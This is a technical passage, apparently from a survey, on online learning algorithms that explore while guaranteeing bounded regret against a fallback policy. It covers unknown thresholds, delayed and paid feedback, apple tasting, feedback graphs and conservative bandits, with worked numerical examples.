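Their algorithms rely on gifts, which are an opponent's mistakes that give extra winnings to a player following an equilibrium strategy, and the player can then risk those winnings. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the general approach, in which the player computes the best reply to a model of the opponent among strategies that can lose at most ε in the worst case, and changes ε during the match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) calls the gift strategies the crux of these algorithms.

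In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average even against someone who always plays rock, so the opponent can't give any gifts. A player who may risk only past gifts can therefore never start to exploit the mistake. The mixture can start because it may lose 1 on the loss scale. It uses this allowance to deviate slightly in the first phase, and its winnings there allow a larger deviation in the second.

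Müller and colleagues point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm don't prove how much their algorithms win from a weak opponent, while the mixture's regret against the best fixed strategy grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. They add that later methods with an adjustable balance between safety and exploitation can have regret proportional to T. But a player who receives gifts early can start exploiting a weak opponent without waiting for a test that may take thousands of rounds.

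Some recent methods limit the risk of each strategy separately. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a strategy with a known worst-case value and allows only strategies whose worst-case value is at most ρ lower, including those the player uses to gather information. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) checks each candidate strategy by computing the opponent's best response to it in the full game, which is possible only when the game is small enough to solve.

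A limit of ρ = 0.01 on each strategy means the player can lose at most 0.01 per hand on average, but this can add up to 100 over 10,000 hands. The mixture limits the expected total loss to a constant but puts no such limit on a single hand. Once α = 1, the learner plays only the learned policy, and a strong opponent may beat it badly for a while before the losses cancel the gains from earlier phases.

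## Setting thresholds without knowing the horizon or the environment

Phased Aggression needs its regret threshold R before play begins, and R should be close to the regret the learned policy will have. That regret depends on the horizon T, which an operator often doesn't know, and on the environment. On adversarial losses, a good learner's regret grows as √T. On independent random losses with a gap Δ between the best and second-best actions, it is of order (ln T)/Δ or less. Ignoring constants, these expressions equal 1,000 and about 138 when T = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.1.

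Two algorithms that Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis published in 2026 estimate R during play. COMPASS-Hedge, from March, uses full information, while DUET, from October, uses only the losses it incurs. Both keep the phases of Phased Aggression and add an outer loop that doubles the estimate of R whenever the learned policy's regret exceeds it.

### What a wrong threshold costs

Suppose the fallback always plays action 2 in the three-action example, where action 1 loses 0.3 in every round and the other two lose 0.4. With the worst-case threshold of 100, Phased Aggression would need 14,000 rounds to reach full weight, but the run lasts only 10,000.

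But on these easy losses, Hedge with a decreasing learning rate never falls more than about 7 behind action 1, so a threshold of 8 would be enough. Each phase would then last 160 rounds instead of 2,000, and the learner would reach full weight after 480 rounds. A threshold that is too large keeps the learner on a poor fallback long after the evidence against it is clear.

A threshold that is too small removes the protection. Suppose the operator sets R = 8 and the losses turn adversarial after round 480. By then the learner is only about 10 ahead of the fallback, and it now plays Hedge alone. Under Hedge's guarantee, it could still lose about 100 to the fallback over the remaining rounds and finish about 90 behind, instead of at most 1. The accounting in Phased Aggression works only if the learned policy's regret stays below R.

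A standard remedy for an unknown horizon is to run the algorithm for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, restarting it each time with the threshold for the new length. With full information, each run has a fallback regret of at most 1, so 20 runs cover a million rounds with a total fallback regret of at most 20. But every run still uses the worst-case threshold, and every restart returns the learner to a tiny mixture weight even if it has already shown that the fallback is poor. Hu and colleagues similarly object that scheduled restarts discard the lead the learner has built over the fallback.

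### COMPASS-Hedge: a threshold that follows the observed regret

COMPASS-Hedge divides play into stages, each with one value of R, and divides each stage into phases, each with one mixture weight. It starts with R = 2 and α = ½. The learned policy is Hedge with a learning rate that decreases with the number of rounds since the phase began, so it doesn't need the horizon. After each round, the learner sees all the losses and computes how far Hedge and the fallback are each behind the best action in the current phase.

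1. If Hedge is more than R behind, the stage ends. The learner doubles R as often as necessary to cover the observed regret, resets α to 1/R and restarts Hedge.
2. Otherwise, if the fallback is more than 2R behind and α is below 1, the phase ends. The learner roughly doubles α and restarts Hedge.
3. Otherwise, Hedge updates as usual.

Each new R is less than twice the regret that triggered the increase, so the threshold can't greatly exceed the regret the learner has experienced. In the three-action example, R rises from 2 to 4 to 8 and then stays at 8.

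| Method in the three-action example | Loss to the fallback if it plays action 1 | Rounds to lasting full weight if it plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phased Aggression, R = 100 | 0.7 | 14,000 |
| Phased Aggression, R = 8, chosen with knowledge of the losses | 0.8 | 480 |
| COMPASS-Hedge | 2.8 | about 1,150 |

Wrong guesses hurt COMPASS-Hedge's results in both columns. When the fallback is optimal, the learner loses about 1 in each of the stages with R = 2 and R = 4 before Hedge exceeds the threshold. When the fallback is poor, the learner reaches full weight within each of these stages but has to start again when R doubles. Even with these restarts, it reaches full weight about twelve times sooner than with the worst-case threshold.

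Hu and colleagues prove three bounds for this one algorithm:

- The fallback regret is of order log² T on any losses.
- The worst-case regret is of order √(T log A) · log² T on adversarial losses, under a condition explained below.
- The regret is of order (log A)(log² T)/Δ on independent random losses with a unique best action.

The first bound can probably be improved. There are at most order log T stages, and the proof bounds each stage's contribution by order log T because it bounds the shortfall of each completed phase from its target gain by 2. The shortfall is no larger than the phase's mixture weight, and the weights of the completed phases in a stage add up to less than 2. Each stage therefore contributes at most a constant, and the total is at most order log T, which matches the rate in the paper's proof sketch.

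Not knowing the environment may increase regret. An operator who knows the horizon and that the losses are adversarial can set R two or three times too high and still keep the fallback regret constant. Hu and colleagues attribute the logarithms to having to guess a regret scale that could lie anywhere between a constant and T. They leave open whether a method without restarts could avoid them. They suggest updates like D-Prod, but nobody has shown that these also reach the fast rate on random losses.

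### How strongly the adversary may react

The bound for adversarial losses requires a condition that the paper calls *controlled adaptivity*. An action's expected loss in a given round may depend on the history of play, but it can differ between any two possible histories by no more than a limit fixed for that round. These limits can vary from round to round, but over any stretch of n rounds they must add up to at most a constant times √n. With a constant of 1, for example, the environment can change its losses in response to the learner by at most 0.01 per round on average over 10,000 rounds.

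A market whose prices drift slightly in response to a trader's orders could satisfy controlled adaptivity, but a poker opponent who switches strategy after noticing that it is losing would not. The usual way to restrict an adversary is to limit its memory. Controlled adaptivity instead limits how strongly the environment can react to past moves, even if it remembers all of them. An adversary with a memory of one round can still react strongly to the last move.

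If the limits add up to n^γ instead, with γ between ½ and 1, the worst-case regret grows as T^γ, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on fallback regret holds without any such condition, because its derivation uses only the losses that occurred.

The experiments give limited support. On daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, a single market history, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to an index fund while two versions of Hedge fell well behind. The second test was a 50,000-round game with three actions for the opponent and twelve for the learner. Average regret fell towards zero, even with a poor fallback. But for this test Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold for raising the mixture weight from 2R to 0.1R. At 0.1R, the weight can double while the learned policy is still behind the fallback, so the runs don't test the algorithm that the theorem covers.

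### DUET: covering arms instead of actions

DUET (Doubling Under Empirical Tests) handles semi-bandit feedback, in which each action is a set of *arms*, such as the links of a route, and the learner sees the loss of each arm it picks.

This feedback weakens the coverage condition. The fallback only has to include every arm in some action it plays, rather than play every action. Hu and colleagues give an example with three arms, in which the fallback plays {1, 2} half the time and {2, 3} the other half. It never plays {1, 3}, but the learner regularly observes the losses of arms 1 and 3 and can add their estimates to evaluate the pair. The coverage in this example is δ = ½.

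The difference grows quickly with the number of combinations. A shop that shows 5 of 20 products has 15,504 possible pages, so a fallback that showed all of them would have a coverage of at most 1/15,504. A fallback that shows just four pages with no products in common, each a quarter of the time, covers every product with δ = ¼. The condition is easy to meet, but the current version of DUET still has to list every action to compute its probabilities, which rules out large networks.

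The learner uses importance-weighted estimates as before, but now divides each observed arm's loss by the total probability of the actions that contain that arm. Let L be the largest loss a whole action can have in one round. DUET starts with R = 2L and α = ½, and after each round it applies two tests to the estimated losses of the current phase.

1. If the learned policy is more than R behind the best fixed action, double R, set α = L/R and begin a new stage.
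2. Otherwise, if the fallback is more than 4R behind the best fixed action and α is below 1, double α and begin a new phase.

If neither applies, the phase continues. Every new phase or stage starts a fresh learned policy.

The order of the tests matters when both thresholds are crossed in the same round. Checking R first ensures that α rises only after a phase in which the learned policy stayed within its threshold, so the learned policy is more than 3R ahead of the fallback at that point. If the tests were reversed, the learned policy could be up to 2R behind the best action when α doubled, and its guaranteed lead over the fallback would be only 2R. The learner would also give more weight to a policy that had just exceeded its threshold.

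### Why a stage costs at most 2L

The proof works on the estimated losses of any single run. In each stage, α starts at L/R and doubles with each new phase, so α·R = 2^(k−1)·L in phase k.

1. *One round can't overshoot by much.* The mixture picks each arm with at least α times the learned policy's probability of picking it. The learned policy's estimated loss in a round is therefore at most L/α, which is never more than R. When a phase ends, the learned policy is at most 2R behind the best action.
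2. *A completed phase gains more than 3αR.* The fallback is more than 4R behind the best action and the learned policy at most R behind. The learner plays the learned policy with weight α, so it gains more than 3αR on the fallback.
3. *The last phase of a stage loses at most 2αR.* This follows from step 1, whether the stage ends because R doubles or because play stops.
4. *The gains pay for the loss.* If the last phase is phase k, the earlier phases have gained at least 3(L + 2L + … + 2^(k−2)L) = 3(2^(k−1) − 1)L. The stage costs at most 2·2^(k−1)L − 3(2^(k−1) − 1)L = (3 − 2^(k−1))L, which is at most 2L.

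With L = 1, the figures are as follows.

| Last phase of the stage | Most it can lose | Least gain from earlier phases | Cost of the stage at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 | −5 |

Only a stage that ends in its first or second phase can cause a loss. The algorithm of Müller and colleagues can use the lower threshold of 2R because it has a bound on the learned policy's regret in advance. DUET gets this information only when the regret crosses R, possibly by a wide margin. A threshold of 3R would be enough for step 4, and the extra R keeps the bound of 2L valid even if the tests are in the wrong order.

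R doubles with each stage, and no estimate in a mixed phase exceeds 2/δ, so the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of T/δ. Adding up the regret over the stages gives the logarithmic bound on fallback regret from the discussion of additive promises. The estimates are correct on average, so the bound also holds for the expected true losses.

### Phases that end on their own data

Competing with the best action also requires limiting how large R grows. Each doubling of R lets the fallback fall further behind before α can rise, so the worst-case bound holds only if R stays in proportion to what a good learner would lose. Hu and colleagues therefore have to bound the learned policy's regret at the moment a phase ends, which ordinary regret bounds don't do.

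An ordinary bound covers a run of fixed length and an action named in advance, but DUET's tests compare the learned policy with whichever action looks best so far, after every round. In the earlier example of two actions with coin-flip losses, a learner trails the luckier action by about 28 on average after 10,000 rounds, although its average regret to either action named in advance is zero. If the learned policy plays each action with probability ½, its largest deficit during the run averages about 44. With R = 20, the first test would end the phase in more than 95% of runs, although no learner could have done better.

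The test therefore tends to stop a phase when chance has made the learned policy look worst. A bound that holds only at round 10,000 doesn't limit how bad the policy can look by chance in earlier rounds. The bound must also hold whatever happened before the phase, because earlier data determined when the phase began.

Hu and colleagues prove suitable bounds in two ways. While the fallback has at least half the weight, its coverage limits the random variation in the estimates. If the losses are also independent draws with a unique best action, a worse action falls steadily behind the best one on average. The probability that the worse action ever leads by x shrinks exponentially in x, no matter how long the phase lasts. With single arms, A = 10, δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, the largest such lead averages at most about 2,640.

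When α = 1, the fallback no longer guarantees observations, and DUET switches to a different learned policy. Its proof constructs an upper bound on the regret so far that never decreases as rounds are added. When the phase stops, this bound is therefore no higher than it would have been if the phase had continued to round T, and a standard argument for fixed-length runs limits its value at that round.

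The same difficulty arises in COMPASS-Hedge, where all losses are visible. For random losses, Hu and colleagues show that the luck of the apparent best action adds at most (ln A + 1)/Δ to the average regret, a bound that equals 21 in the three-action example. When two actions tie, as in the coin-flip example, the luck grows as √T and increases R, so both algorithms need a unique best action for their fast rates.

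None of this affects the protection of the fallback, because the argument for 2L per stage holds on every run, even when a phase ends unluckily.

### The theorem in numbers

When each action is a single arm, DUET's bounds depend on

J = 3 + ⌈log₂(2T/δ)⌉,

which limits both the number of stages and the number of phases in each. The fallback bound given earlier equals 2J, and the worst-case regret on adversarial losses is at most

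c · J³ · √(T ln(eA)/δ) + c · J²,

where c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

If A = 10, δ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, then J = 28 and the fallback regret is at most 56. This is negligible over a million rounds, and the operator doesn't need to know the horizon or the kind of environment. With a known horizon, Müller and colleagues guarantee a fallback regret of at most 1.

With c = 1, the second bound is about 126 million, but no learner can lose more than 1 million in a million rounds. The bound for random losses doesn't help either. With c = 1, it is about 4 million divided by Δ, and Δ is at most 1, so the bound is at least about 4 million.

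Most of the excess comes from J³, which is about 22,000. The proof allows for up to J² = 784 phases and bounds the regret of each as if it lasted a million rounds, although all the phases together last only a million. The last factor of J arises because the proof counts a stage's threshold once for every phase in the stage. Even if a tighter proof removed one factor of J, the bound would still be 4.5 million. With c = 1, the bound first drops below T at about 310 billion rounds, and the true constant is larger because one step of the proof alone contributes a factor of 100.

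Knowing the horizon doesn't make the guarantee much more useful here. The formula of Müller and colleagues gives R ≈ 21,460, or 32,768 after rounding up to a power of two, and summing over their phases then gives a bound of about 990,000. Exp3 without a fallback has a bound of 6,786 against every action, including the fallback if that is a single policy named in advance. An operator who can accept losing 6,786 relative to the fallback therefore gets a far better guarantee of finding a good action from Exp3 alone than from DUET.

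DUET's second bound implies that the average regret per round eventually goes to zero, roughly as 1/√T, but it gives no usable figure for the first million rounds. The actual regret may be far lower than the bound. The DUET paper contains no experiments, so an operator would have to simulate the algorithm on realistic losses to find out how long it takes to stop relying on a poor fallback policy.

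## Allowing for late and missing observations

The methods so far assume that the learner sees the loss of its action before the next round begins. This assumption can fail in three ways. The loss may arrive late, as when a customer sees an advertisement today and buys the product next week. Observing the loss may be burdensome, since a website that wants ratings has to interrupt its users to ask for them. The learner's action may also prevent the observation. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

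### How pending losses distort the test

Suppose the loss of round t arrives at the end of round t + dₜ, and call it *pending* until then. The total delay is D = Σₜ dₜ. The environment fixes all losses and delays in advance, so a delay doesn't depend on which action the learner draws.

Phased Aggression raises the mixture weight α when the fallback's estimated loss exceeds the best action's by a large enough margin. With delays, the learner can run this test only on the losses that have arrived. Suppose α is tiny, the fallback plays action 1 with probability 0.1, and action 1 looks best so far. The learner draws action 1 again and incurs a loss of 1 that is still pending. When the loss arrives, its estimate of 1/0.1 = 10 adds 10 to action 1's total and 1 to the fallback's, so the fallback's estimated shortfall against action 1 drops by 9.

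A few pending losses like this can make a good fallback fail the test. The learner then raises α based on evidence that disappears a few rounds later, and the completed phase hasn't produced the gain that was supposed to offset losses in the next one. Hu and colleagues call this a hidden debt.

Pending losses can also make the fallback look better than it is, but by much less. While α is at most ½, the fallback's estimated loss in any round is at most 2, so each pending loss reduces the fallback's measured shortfall by at most 2.

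### The size of the correction

Prudent-Banker, which Hu and colleagues published in May 2026, raises the threshold by the most that pending losses could change the result.

If m losses are pending at once, the newest must have a delay of at least 1 round, the next newest at least 2, and so on. Together they account for a delay of at least 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, which can't exceed D. Solving for m gives

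m ≤ (√(8D + 1) − 1)/2.

While α ≤ ½, no estimate exceeds 2/δ, so pending losses can shift the comparison by at most 2m/δ. The learner therefore raises α only when

q·L̂ − minₐ L̂(a) > 2R + (√(8D + 1) − 1)/δ,

where L̂ contains only the losses that have arrived in the current phase. With D = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, at most 140 losses can be pending, and the correction is about 2,800.

The phase accounting then works as before. When the test succeeds, the pending losses can reduce the fallback's observed gap to the best action by no more than the correction, so the fallback is still more than 2R behind the best action on all the losses of the phase. The learned policy is at most R behind the best action on average, so it is at least R ahead of the fallback.

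The correction looks larger than it needs to be. The total delay, D, is a poor guide to how many losses are pending at one time. If every loss in a run of 10,000 rounds arrives one round late, D is 10,000 but only one loss is ever pending. For 140 losses to be pending at once, 140 rounds in a row must return no loss. The learner can count its own outstanding observations, so it could use that count instead of the bound. With one pending loss and δ = 0.1, the correction would be 20.

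The allowance of 2/δ per loss also seems larger than necessary for a guarantee that holds only on average. Until a loss arrives, nothing in Prudent-Banker depends on which action the learner drew in that round, so the pending estimate is still correct on average when the test succeeds. Its average effect is a difference between two true losses, which is at most 1. By this argument, an allowance of 1 per pending loss would be enough, which gives 140 in the example instead of 2,800.

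### Banker-OMD: mirror descent on credit

The learned policy must also handle delays. Ordinary mirror descent starts each update from the result of the previous one, and that result isn't available while the previous loss is pending. *Banker Online Mirror Descent* (Huang, Dai and Huang, 2023) solves this with a method called Banker-OMD, which Prudent-Banker uses for its learned policy.

The idea comes from the regret proof. Let σₜ be one divided by the learning rate in round t. For any comparator u, playing pₜ adds σₜ·KL(u‖pₜ) to the regret bound. Huang and colleagues call this addition a withdrawal. When the loss arrives, the learner computes the updated distribution zₜ, and the bound falls by σₜ·KL(u‖zₜ), a saving. Each round also adds a small term proportional to 1/σₜ. Ordinary mirror descent plays zₜ in round t + 1, so each saving offsets the next withdrawal and only the first withdrawal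 remains.

Banker-OMD can cover a round with unused savings from any earlier rounds whose losses have arrived. It plays a weighted average of the updated distributions from those rounds. With the KL penalty, this is a geometric average, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the savings fall short, the learner borrows the rest by including the uniform distribution in the average. Each unit it borrows adds at most ln A to the regret bound.

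Suppose every loss arrives one round late and the learning rate is constant. In rounds 1 and 2 nothing has arrived, so the learner borrows twice and plays the uniform distribution. It plays z₁ in round 3, z₂ in round 4, and so on. This amounts to running two copies of mirror descent, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds. When delays are irregular, the learner pools whatever savings it has. It also chooses a smaller σₜ in rounds with many pending losses, which limits borrowing.

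For a standard bandit problem without a fallback, Banker-OMD has regret of order √(AT) + √(AD log D). Specialised methods improve the delay term to √(D log A), the best possible order. With A = 10 and D = 10,000, the delay term is about 960 for Banker-OMD and 152 for the specialised methods, ignoring constants. Although its delay term is larger, Banker-OMD handles delays separately from the rest of the algorithm, which makes it easier to combine with the mixture.

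### Two kinds of restart

Both R and the correction depend on D, which is unknown in advance. Setting D to its worst-case value, which is of order T² when all feedback arrives at the end of the run, would make the correction of order T, and the learner would hardly ever leave the fallback. Prudent-Banker instead starts with a guess of D = 1 and uses two kinds of restart.

After a successful test, the learner does a *soft restart*, doubling α and starting a new phase with a fresh learned policy, as in the version without delays.

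A *hard restart* happens when the delay since the last restart exceeds the guess. The learner then raises the guess, recalculates R and the correction, and sets α back to 1/R. COMPASS-Hedge uses the same kind of outer loop, but its trigger is regret rather than delay. A hard restart makes the mixture weight tiny again even if the fallback is clearly poor.

Each guess adds at most 1 to the regret against the fallback. Each new guess is at least double the previous one, so there are at most ⌈log₂ D⌉ + 1 guesses. When D = 10,000, the regret against the fallback is therefore at most 15.

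The formal pseudocode needs one change before it can be implemented. It adds up the delays of all rounds so far, but the learner can't yet know the delays of losses that are still pending. The learner can instead count the pending losses in each round and add up the counts, as Banker-OMD already does to set its learning rate. This total never exceeds D, and the triangular argument above also applies to it.

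Losses that never arrive inflate both totals. If 100 records disappear early in a run of 10,000 rounds, they stay pending to the end and add almost a million to D. When records disappear at random with a known probability, the learner can avoid this by including that probability when it calculates the chance of observing a loss. If 20% disappear, it divides each remaining loss by 0.8 times the action's probability. This correction fails if the loss affects whether its record disappears, for example because dissatisfied customers leave without giving a rating.

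### What the bounds say about delay

Hu and colleagues state a worst-case regret of order √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), up to logarithmic factors, and a fallback regret of order log D. Their proof supports a somewhat weaker worst-case bound. The correction is part of the threshold, so the fallback can fall that much further behind in every phase, which adds a term of order √D/δ. The last step of the proof drops the factor 1/δ as if it were a constant. With D = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the term is 1,000 instead of 316. An allowance of 1 per pending loss would reduce this term to order √D and restore the stated bound.

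In practice, delay matters mainly through R. With A = 10, δ = 0.1, T = 1,000,000 and D = 10,000, the paper's formula for R gives about 14,400 without delays and 28,800 with them. The correction adds only 2,800 to a threshold that is already 57,600. If the best action gains 0.1 more per round than the fallback, the first phase alone takes about 600,000 rounds.

The paper also proves a lower bound of order √(D/δ) for any learner whose fallback regret is at most log D. The proof applies the earlier two-environment argument to a run divided into batches, with each batch's losses hidden until the batch ends.

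This lower bound matches the upper bound only when the total delay D is about as large as T. If each batch has q rounds, D is about qT, but the proof still gives a lower bound of only order √(T/δ), which Müller and colleagues had already proved without delays. For long delays, the known lower bound on the delay term is √(D log A), which applies to learners without a fallback policy. It is still open whether the delay term must be larger by a factor of √(1/δ) for a safe learner under long delays.

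### The delay experiment

The Prudent-Banker experiment described earlier, with 50,000 rounds, 100 arms and δ = 0.001, also included three patterns of delay. About 3% of losses arrived late in each pattern. Hu and colleagues redrew each arm's mean loss about 500 times during the run.

| Delay of the late losses | Total delay D | Prudent-Banker's loss compared with the fallback's |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1,545 | Mostly higher |
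| Geometric, 2.5 rounds on average | 3,927 | Lower for a long stretch, then about equal |
| Pareto, with occasional long delays | 2,065 | Mostly lower |

With delays, α no longer stayed at 1 but rose and fell repeatedly as hard restarts sent the learner back to the fallback.

The delays were mild. Even in the geometric pattern, the average number of pending losses was 3,927/50,000, or about 0.08. The correction formula allows for 88 pending losses and, because δ is so small, gives about 176,000, more than three times the length of the run. Even without delays, the runs could not have reached the published threshold, and the paper doesn't list the smaller constants they must have used.

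The choice of fallback also limits the experiment. Hu and colleagues describe a fallback built around the best arm in hindsight as a diagnostic, and it leaves very little to learn. Each arm's mean changes so often that all the arms have similar averages over the full run. The best arm is only about 0.03 per round better than the average arm, and the fallback already plays it 90% of the time. Playing it every round would save only about 150 over 50,000 rounds.

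Chance variation is far larger than that. While α is small, the learner draws each of the other arms about 50 times in the whole run, and the estimated total loss of such an arm has a standard deviation of about 4,000. A rise in α may therefore be due to chance rather than a real weakness in the fallback. The experiment shows how the restarts behave, but an operator would also want to know how quickly the learner abandons a poor fallback when feedback is late.

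### Paying for observations

*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studies a learner that sees nothing for free. In each round it plays one action and can buy a look at the losses of any number of actions, at a price of c each. Its regret includes the payments. The paper's algorithm has worst-case regret of order

(cA ln A)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(T ln A),

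and no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If observations are free, only the full-information rate of √(T ln A) remains.

The exponent comes from balancing payments for observations against regret from imperfect estimates. Suppose the learner observes each action with probability r per round, paying cArT in total. Its importance-weighted estimates have variance of order 1/r, so its regret is of order √(T ln A/r). Buying more observations reduces the regret but increases the payments, and the two are equal when r = (ln A)^(1/3) / ((cA)^(2/3) · T^(1/3)). With A = 10, T = 10,000 and c = 0.1, r is about 0.06. The learner then buys about 6,100 of the 100,000 possible observations, and its payments and regret are each about 613, before constants in the regret.

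The effect of paid observations on a learner with a fallback depends on who pays for them. If a separate research budget covers the payments, the learner can observe the alternatives while playing the fallback. As with free extra observations, (A,B)-Prod can then run on the estimates and keep its fallback regret below 1.4, in this case with a learning rate of at most r/2.

If the payments count as losses, a constant fallback regret is again too restrictive. The fallback never buys observations, so when it is the best policy, every purchase adds to fallback regret. A limit of C allows only C/c purchases at price c each, and the learner can't reliably detect a difference in loss much smaller than √(c/C). With C = 1 and c = 0.1, it can buy ten observations and may miss a difference of about 0.3 per round, which adds up to about 3,200 over 10,000 rounds. Spreading the fallback's probability over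 more actions doesn't help, because playing an action no longer reveals its loss. To restore regret of order T^(2/3), the operator has to let C grow at that rate too.

The payments can be much smaller when losses are stochastic, because the learner rarely needs to buy more data once it is confident about which action is best. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives a single algorithm for both stochastic and adversarial losses. In its analysis, buying observations with probability r affects regret much as forced exploration at a rate of about cAr does.

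In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025) extend this to actions whose losses depend on d features of the user. On adversarial losses, their method has regret of order (cAd)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. On stochastic losses with a gap Δ, they expect the cost of information to be of order (cAd/Δ²) log T. With c = 0.1, A = 10, d = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the adversarial expression is about 800 at 10,000 rounds and the stochastic one is about 4,600, so the slower growth of the stochastic expression doesn't help yet. At a million rounds, they are about 17,100 and 6,900.

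The paper offers two algorithms. One achieves the log T rate but can do badly when some kinds of user are very rare. The other avoids this problem, but its rate has extra logarithmic factors. Both require knowing the exact distribution of users' features, which a company would normally have to estimate.

In a model from Tucker and colleagues (2023), as described by Baudry and colleagues, the learner can pay to see the reward of only the action it played. The regret is still at least of order c^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and a safe learner would again need the fallback's coverage, because it can't buy information about actions it doesn't play. *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (2021) replaces the price with a fixed limit on the number of observations. For stochastic rewards, its bounds are similar to those for paid observations once the limit reaches order T^(2/3), and they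 also cover smaller limits.

### When an action hides the outcome

A bank that refuses a loan usually can't pay to find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the apple-tasting problem from the discussion of bandit feedback, where one action reveals the losses of both actions and the other reveals nothing. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the learner sees a description of each case before it decides. Its examples are spam filtering and decisions about releasing prisoners. Users rarely check the emails that a filter has removed, and nobody learns whether a prisoner who wasn't released would have reoffended.

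Suppose a bank incurs a loss of 1 whenever it lends to someone who defaults or refuses someone who would repay. The bank sees the defaults, but it can discover wrongful refusals only by lending to applicants it would otherwise refuse. Raman and colleagues describe a method by Helmbold and colleagues (2000) that starts with a learner which would make at most M₊ mistaken loans and M₋ mistaken refusals if it saw every outcome. Whenever this learner would refuse an applicant, the bank lends anyway with probability p.

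These trial loans add at most pT mistakes. Each mistaken refusal repeats about 1/p times before a trial loan exposes it, which adds about M₋/p mistakes in total. With p = √(M₋/T), these two amounts are equal and the expected number of mistakes is at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋). For M₋ = 1 and T = 10,000, the bank makes a trial loan in 1% of the cases it would otherwise refuse, and the expected number of mistakes is at most about 200 more than M₊.

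The difficulty depends on which kind of mistake is possible. If exactly one of infinitely many applicant types defaults, the bank can lend to everyone until the first default reveals that type, so it makes only one mistake. If exactly one type repays, a bank that refuses everyone never finds out which, and the number of mistakes grows as √T. With full information, the bank would make at most one mistake in either case. Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the learner's class fits every outcome, the number of mistakes must be constant, of order √T or proportional to T, depending on the class. When no rule fits perfectly, the regret is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, for every class that is learnable with full information.

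These √T rates allow trial loans that a strict guarantee relative to the fallback would forbid. As in the earlier apple-tasting example, if the fallback refuses everyone, keeping regret to the fallback at or below C limits the probability p of a trial loan to at most C/T, so a mistaken refusal can repeat about T/C times. Setting C = √T restores the √T rate, but an ordinary learner already has that guarantee without a fallback.

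Letting the learner choose the order of the cases doesn't solve this either. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner picks which case to decide next but still receives no feedback on a case it rejects.

### Feedback graphs and what a fallback reveals

A *feedback graph* describes which losses each action reveals. Every action is a point, and an arrow from action a to action b means that playing a reveals the loss of b. Under bandit feedback, each action has an arrow only to itself. Under full information, every action has an arrow to every action. In apple tasting, lending has arrows to both actions and refusing has none.

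Raman and colleagues credit Alon and colleagues (2015) with sorting these graphs into three types, each with its own rate of regret:

- If every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the other actions, the regret is of order √T. Bandit feedback and apple tasting are of this type.
- If some action fails that condition but every loss is still visible from somewhere, the regret is of order T^(2/3). The learner may have to play a bad action just for the information, which works like paying for observations.
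- If no action reveals the loss of some action, the regret can be proportional to T.

*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a similar classification for *partial monitoring*, a broader setting in which feedback can be any signal related to the losses. It adds a trivial class with constant regret and also places apple tasting in the √T class.

The graph also changes what coverage means for a fallback, because the phase argument requires a minimum chance of *observing* each action's loss, which can differ from the chance of playing that action. A fallback that always lends reveals both losses in every round, even though it never refuses anyone, while one that always refuses reveals neither. A fallback that lends to a random 10% of applicants reveals both losses with probability 0.1, so δ can be 0.1 in the formulas for the estimates. Once α reaches 1, the fallback no longer provides observations,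 and the learned policy has to explore with a method suited to the graph.

For decisions that depend on the applicant, the fallback needs this coverage for every kind of applicant. Consider a bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score and refuses everyone below it. It may lend to 70% of its 10,000 applicants and have excellent data on them, but it learns nothing about the other 3,000. A learner with this fallback can safely become stricter above the cut-off, where it sees the outcomes, but not more generous below it.

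If the bank already approves 1% of low-scoring applicants at random, the fallback supplies about 30 outcomes at no extra loss. That is enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 in the repayment rate, but detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 400 loans. Smoothing the fallback by introducing random approvals just for the learner could add up to 30 to the loss.

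## Exploring from a reward budget: conservative bandits

The mixtures of the previous sections don't work under bandit feedback if the fallback always plays the same action, because it has no coverage of the other actions. Conservative bandit methods work with such a fallback, but with a weaker guarantee that the learner keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the fallback's reward at all times. These methods use rewards instead of losses, so higher is better from here on, and regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's.

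### The reward budget

Let b be the fallback's mean reward per round and rₛ the mean reward of the action the learner plays in round s. Wu and colleagues define the reward budget after t rounds as

Zₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ rₛ − (1 − ε)bt.

The budget Zₜ is the reward earned so far minus the amount the learner has promised to keep. The promise holds exactly when Zₜ never falls below zero.

In the earlier example, the fallback earns b = 0.5, ε is 0.1, one alternative has mean 0.6 and three have mean 0.4. The learner must average at least 0.45 per round, so each action changes the budget as follows.

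| Action played | Mean reward | Change in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Best alternative | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| Any other alternative | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Unknown action that pays nothing | 0 | −0.45 |

If these means were known, the learner could play the best alternative from the first round. Otherwise, it has to allow for an untried action yielding no reward, which would leave it 0.45 short of that round's required reward. It therefore plays the fallback nine times, building a surplus of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and tries a new action in round 10. If that action yields nothing, the learner's total reward over ten rounds is 4.5, exactly 90% of the fallback's 5.

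### Saving before exploring

The simplest method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays the fallback until the budget could cover the worst-case regret of a standard bandit algorithm over the whole run, then switches to that algorithm for good. The algorithm is UCB (upper confidence bound), which always plays the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

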